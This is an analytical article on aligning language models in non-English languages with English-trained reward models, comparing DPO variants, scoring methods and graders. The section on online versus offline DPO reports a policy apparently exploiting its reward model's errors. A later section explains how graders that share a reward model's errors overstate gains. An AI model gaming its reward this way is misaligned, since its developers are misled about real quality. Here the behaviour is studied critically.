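This is the best sign so far that the method can work outside well-resourced languages, but it depends on scorers whose accuracy in these languages is unknown. The translated RewardBench, which the team used to justify its reward model and judges, includes none of the four languages. If the judges process Maltese poorly, they might reward the same superficial features as the reward model.

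All 14 languages in the study are European and use the Latin script. The results therefore provide little evidence about Korean, Thai or Hindi, where earlier English-trained reward models lost much more accuracy.

### Tests of the individual choices

The team varied parts of the procedure with EuroLLM-9B to find out which ones mattered.

The first experiment tested whether translating the prompts helps. DPO on English pairs alone raised the average score in the six other languages by 0.4 points, while DPO on pairs in each language raised it by 0.9. Zhang and colleagues call this their most direct evidence that relative scores stay reliable despite translation errors. But the whole advantage comes from Italian, where the score on one knowledge test rose sharply. In the other five languages, English pairs did slightly better on average (0.6 points against 0.3). A developer may therefore get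 much of the benefit on fixed-answer tests without any target-language data.

The next test replaced the policy's own answers with answers from aya-3B (off-policy data). The average gain from training on all seven languages fell from 0.4 points to 0.2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the source of the answers matters more than their quality. However, aya-3B is a smaller model with lower scores, so the test changed both the source and the quality. Answers from a stronger model would have been a better test.

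The language of the prompt mattered more. When the team trained on all seven languages together, a pair could contain a chosen answer in one language and a rejected answer in another. Leaving out Italian, where the results went the other way, the average change was +0.7 points with prompts in the chosen answer's language, −2.2 with prompts in the rejected answer's language, and −1.3 with prompts in a random language. This makes sense, because a Danish prompt with a chosen answer in French and a rejected one in Danish trains the policy to reply in the wrong language.

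Pairing answers in different languages also brings back the offsets, which cancel only when both answers are in the same language. The offsets were small for EuroLLM-9B's answers, whose average score differed by at most 0.9 points between languages, while scores within a language had a standard deviation of about 6. They may be larger for languages such as Ukrainian, whose answers another Skywork reward model scored much higher than English ones. A developer working with such languages should build each pair from answers in one language, even when training on many languages together.

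These similar averages don't show that the reward model ranked the answers well. A scorer that gave random numbers would also have similar averages in every language.

### Labelling once or throughout training

The last test compared offline DPO, which builds the pairs once before training, with online DPO, which keeps generating and scoring new answers as the policy changes. In Danish, offline DPO raised EuroLLM-9B's average score by about 0.6 points, while online DPO left it within 0.2 points of the starting score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the online policy learned to exploit the reward model's errors because it kept training on that model's scores for its new answers.

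*WildReward* (2026), which introduces a reward model trained on real user conversations instead of preference pairs, reports the opposite. Offline DPO on the best and worst of four answers produced almost no improvement, while online DPO with eight fresh answers per prompt worked well. The paper recommends online DPO for testing reward models. Its tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy and did not examine transfer between languages.

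The two studies differ in policy, reward model, tests and number of answers. Zhang and colleagues' online version generated only 16 answers per prompt, compared with 64 offline, and they describe their result as suggestive. Over-optimisation is a good reason to expect problems with online training, but a half-point difference in one language is weak evidence of it.

### Three ways to score an answer in another language

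So far, the reward model has scored a target-language answer next to a target-language prompt. Because the prompts started out in English, a developer could also show the reward model the English version. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* compares three options:

- **As written:** a Spanish answer with the Spanish prompt.
- **Translated answer:** the Spanish answer translated into English, with the English prompt.
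- **English prompt:** the Spanish answer as written, with the English prompt and an added instruction to answer only in Spanish.

The reward came from a version of Llama 3 8B trained with DPO on English preferences. Each answer's score was the scaled log-ratio of its probabilities under this model and the model before DPO, minus a penalty for length. The policy generated ten answers to each of 3,000 prompts per language, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed a preference pair.

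The team checked 100 pairs per language against GPT-4o's choices, then trained the policy for one round with each method. GPT-4 compared the trained policies' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The table averages the per-language figures for Spanish, Russian, German and French.

| Scoring method | Agreement with GPT-4o | Win rate, corrected for length | Win rate, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before this training | | 11.0 | 12.8 |
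| As written | 56 | 12.5 | 18.6 |
| Translated answer | 47 | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| English prompt | 65 | 15.5 | 20.7 |

Using the English prompt worked best in all four languages. Scoring the answer as written raised the win rate, corrected for answer length, by 4.1 points in French but did not raise it in German. This method's uncorrected gain of 5.8 points was almost four times its corrected gain, so much of the apparent improvement came from longer answers.

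Scoring translated answers made the policy worse in every language except English. The team suggests that translation distorts the answers. Using a log-ratio as the reward may have made this worse, because it depends on the probability of the exact wording, and translation replaces all of the wording. A classifier reward model might cope better with translated answers, but the team didn't test this.

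The English prompt may have helped because the model follows a task better in the language of its preference training, or because the added instruction helped it lower the scores of answers in the wrong language. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Trying the same approach with an ordinary English-trained reward model would take almost no extra work, since the developer already has the English prompts.

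The paper also trained a policy in English, Bengali, Swahili and Thai for two rounds, using the English-prompt method. The corrected win rate rose from 10.3% to 23.2% in Thai and from 3.0% to 7.9% in Bengali, but only from 2.6% to 3.2% in Swahili. The reward model can only choose among answers the policy writes, so it can do little when nearly all are poor.

In the main experiment, 1,000 prompts per language raised the average corrected win rate by 3.6 points, most of the 5.5-point gain from 5,000 prompts. Results for French got worse between 3,000 and 5,000 prompts.

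Zhang and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter model trained with this method scored 3.6 to 10.0 points below the original EuroLLM-9B on EuroEval. The two models had different pretraining, so this comparison is weak evidence about which training method is better.

### When the grader shares the reward model's errors

A policy trained on a reward model's choices will usually score higher on that same reward model, whether or not it has improved. For example, suppose that each score is the answer's true quality plus an error, and that quality and error vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Choosing the best of four answers raises the score by about 1.03 standard deviations on average, or 1.46 points.

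Half of that increase, 0.73 points, is better quality. The rest comes from choosing answers that the reward model happened to overrate. A grader with the same errors would measure the full 1.46-point increase, while one with unrelated errors would measure 0.73 on average. If the grader were a different English-trained reward model, the measured increase would probably fall in between, since both models may overrate long answers or miss impolite Korean.

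A weaker version of the problem arises when researchers use an English-trained reward model only to compare policies. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, did this in August 2026 to evaluate a new training method, CRPO. For each prompt in the target language, CRPO ranks four answers in a fixed order:

1. The chosen answer in the target language.
2. The chosen answer in English.
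3. The rejected answer in the target language.
4. The rejected answer in English.

The loss then applies the DPO comparison to all six pairs in this list, with more weight on some pairs than others:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i \text{ ranked above } j} \Delta_{ij}\, \log\big(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the scaled log-ratio for answer $i$, as in DPO, and the weight $\Delta_{ij}$ depends on the assigned values of the two answers and their current positions in the policy's own ranking. The order is fixed in advance, so the method never compares reward scores across languages. The preference pairs came from 3,000 UltraFeedback examples translated with OpenAI's gpt-5-chat.

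Lee and colleagues tested CRPO with three policies in Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali. As one measure of quality, they scored the answers with Skywork, the reward model Zhang and colleagues had used to build preference pairs. They describe this as more objective than win rates. Skywork played no part in training, so the evaluation isn't fully circular. But CRPO transfers English preferences to other languages, and Skywork also learned English preferences, so its scores are a poor test of whether Swahili speakers would like the answers.

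The paper also reports win rates from gpt-5-chat, and the next table compares the two graders in Swahili. The baseline is the same policy after supervised training only. CLO is an earlier method that always treats the target-language answer as chosen and the English one as rejected.

| Policy | Method | Change in average Skywork score | Win rate with gpt-5-chat, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
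| Llama 2 7B | DPO | −0.06 | 38.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | CLO | +0.44 | 44.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | CRPO | +0.73 | 44.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | +0.28 | 46.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | CLO | −0.04 | 43.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | CRPO | +1.61 | 61.8 |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | −0.85 | 28.0 |
| Mistral 7B | CLO | −0.31 | 35.2 |
| Mistral 7B | CRPO | +0.63 | 50.8 |

The graders disagreed in three of the nine rows, where Skywork scored the trained policy higher than the baseline but gpt-5-chat preferred the baseline's answers. In Chinese, Indonesian and Korean, they disagreed in only one of 27 comparisons, and that one was within the margin of error.

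The graders used different prompts, which may explain some of the disagreement in Swahili. But the pattern also fits a reward model that is less reliable in languages with less text online. Lee and colleagues left Bengali out of the Skywork comparison. With gpt-5-chat as the grader, CRPO made Llama 2 clearly worse in Bengali, with a win rate of 37.5%.

Neither grader can replace people who speak these languages. Since gpt-5-chat also translated the training data, it may favour policies that have picked up its phrasing. This bias is less likely to distort comparisons between the methods, which all used the same translations, than comparisons with text written by native speakers.
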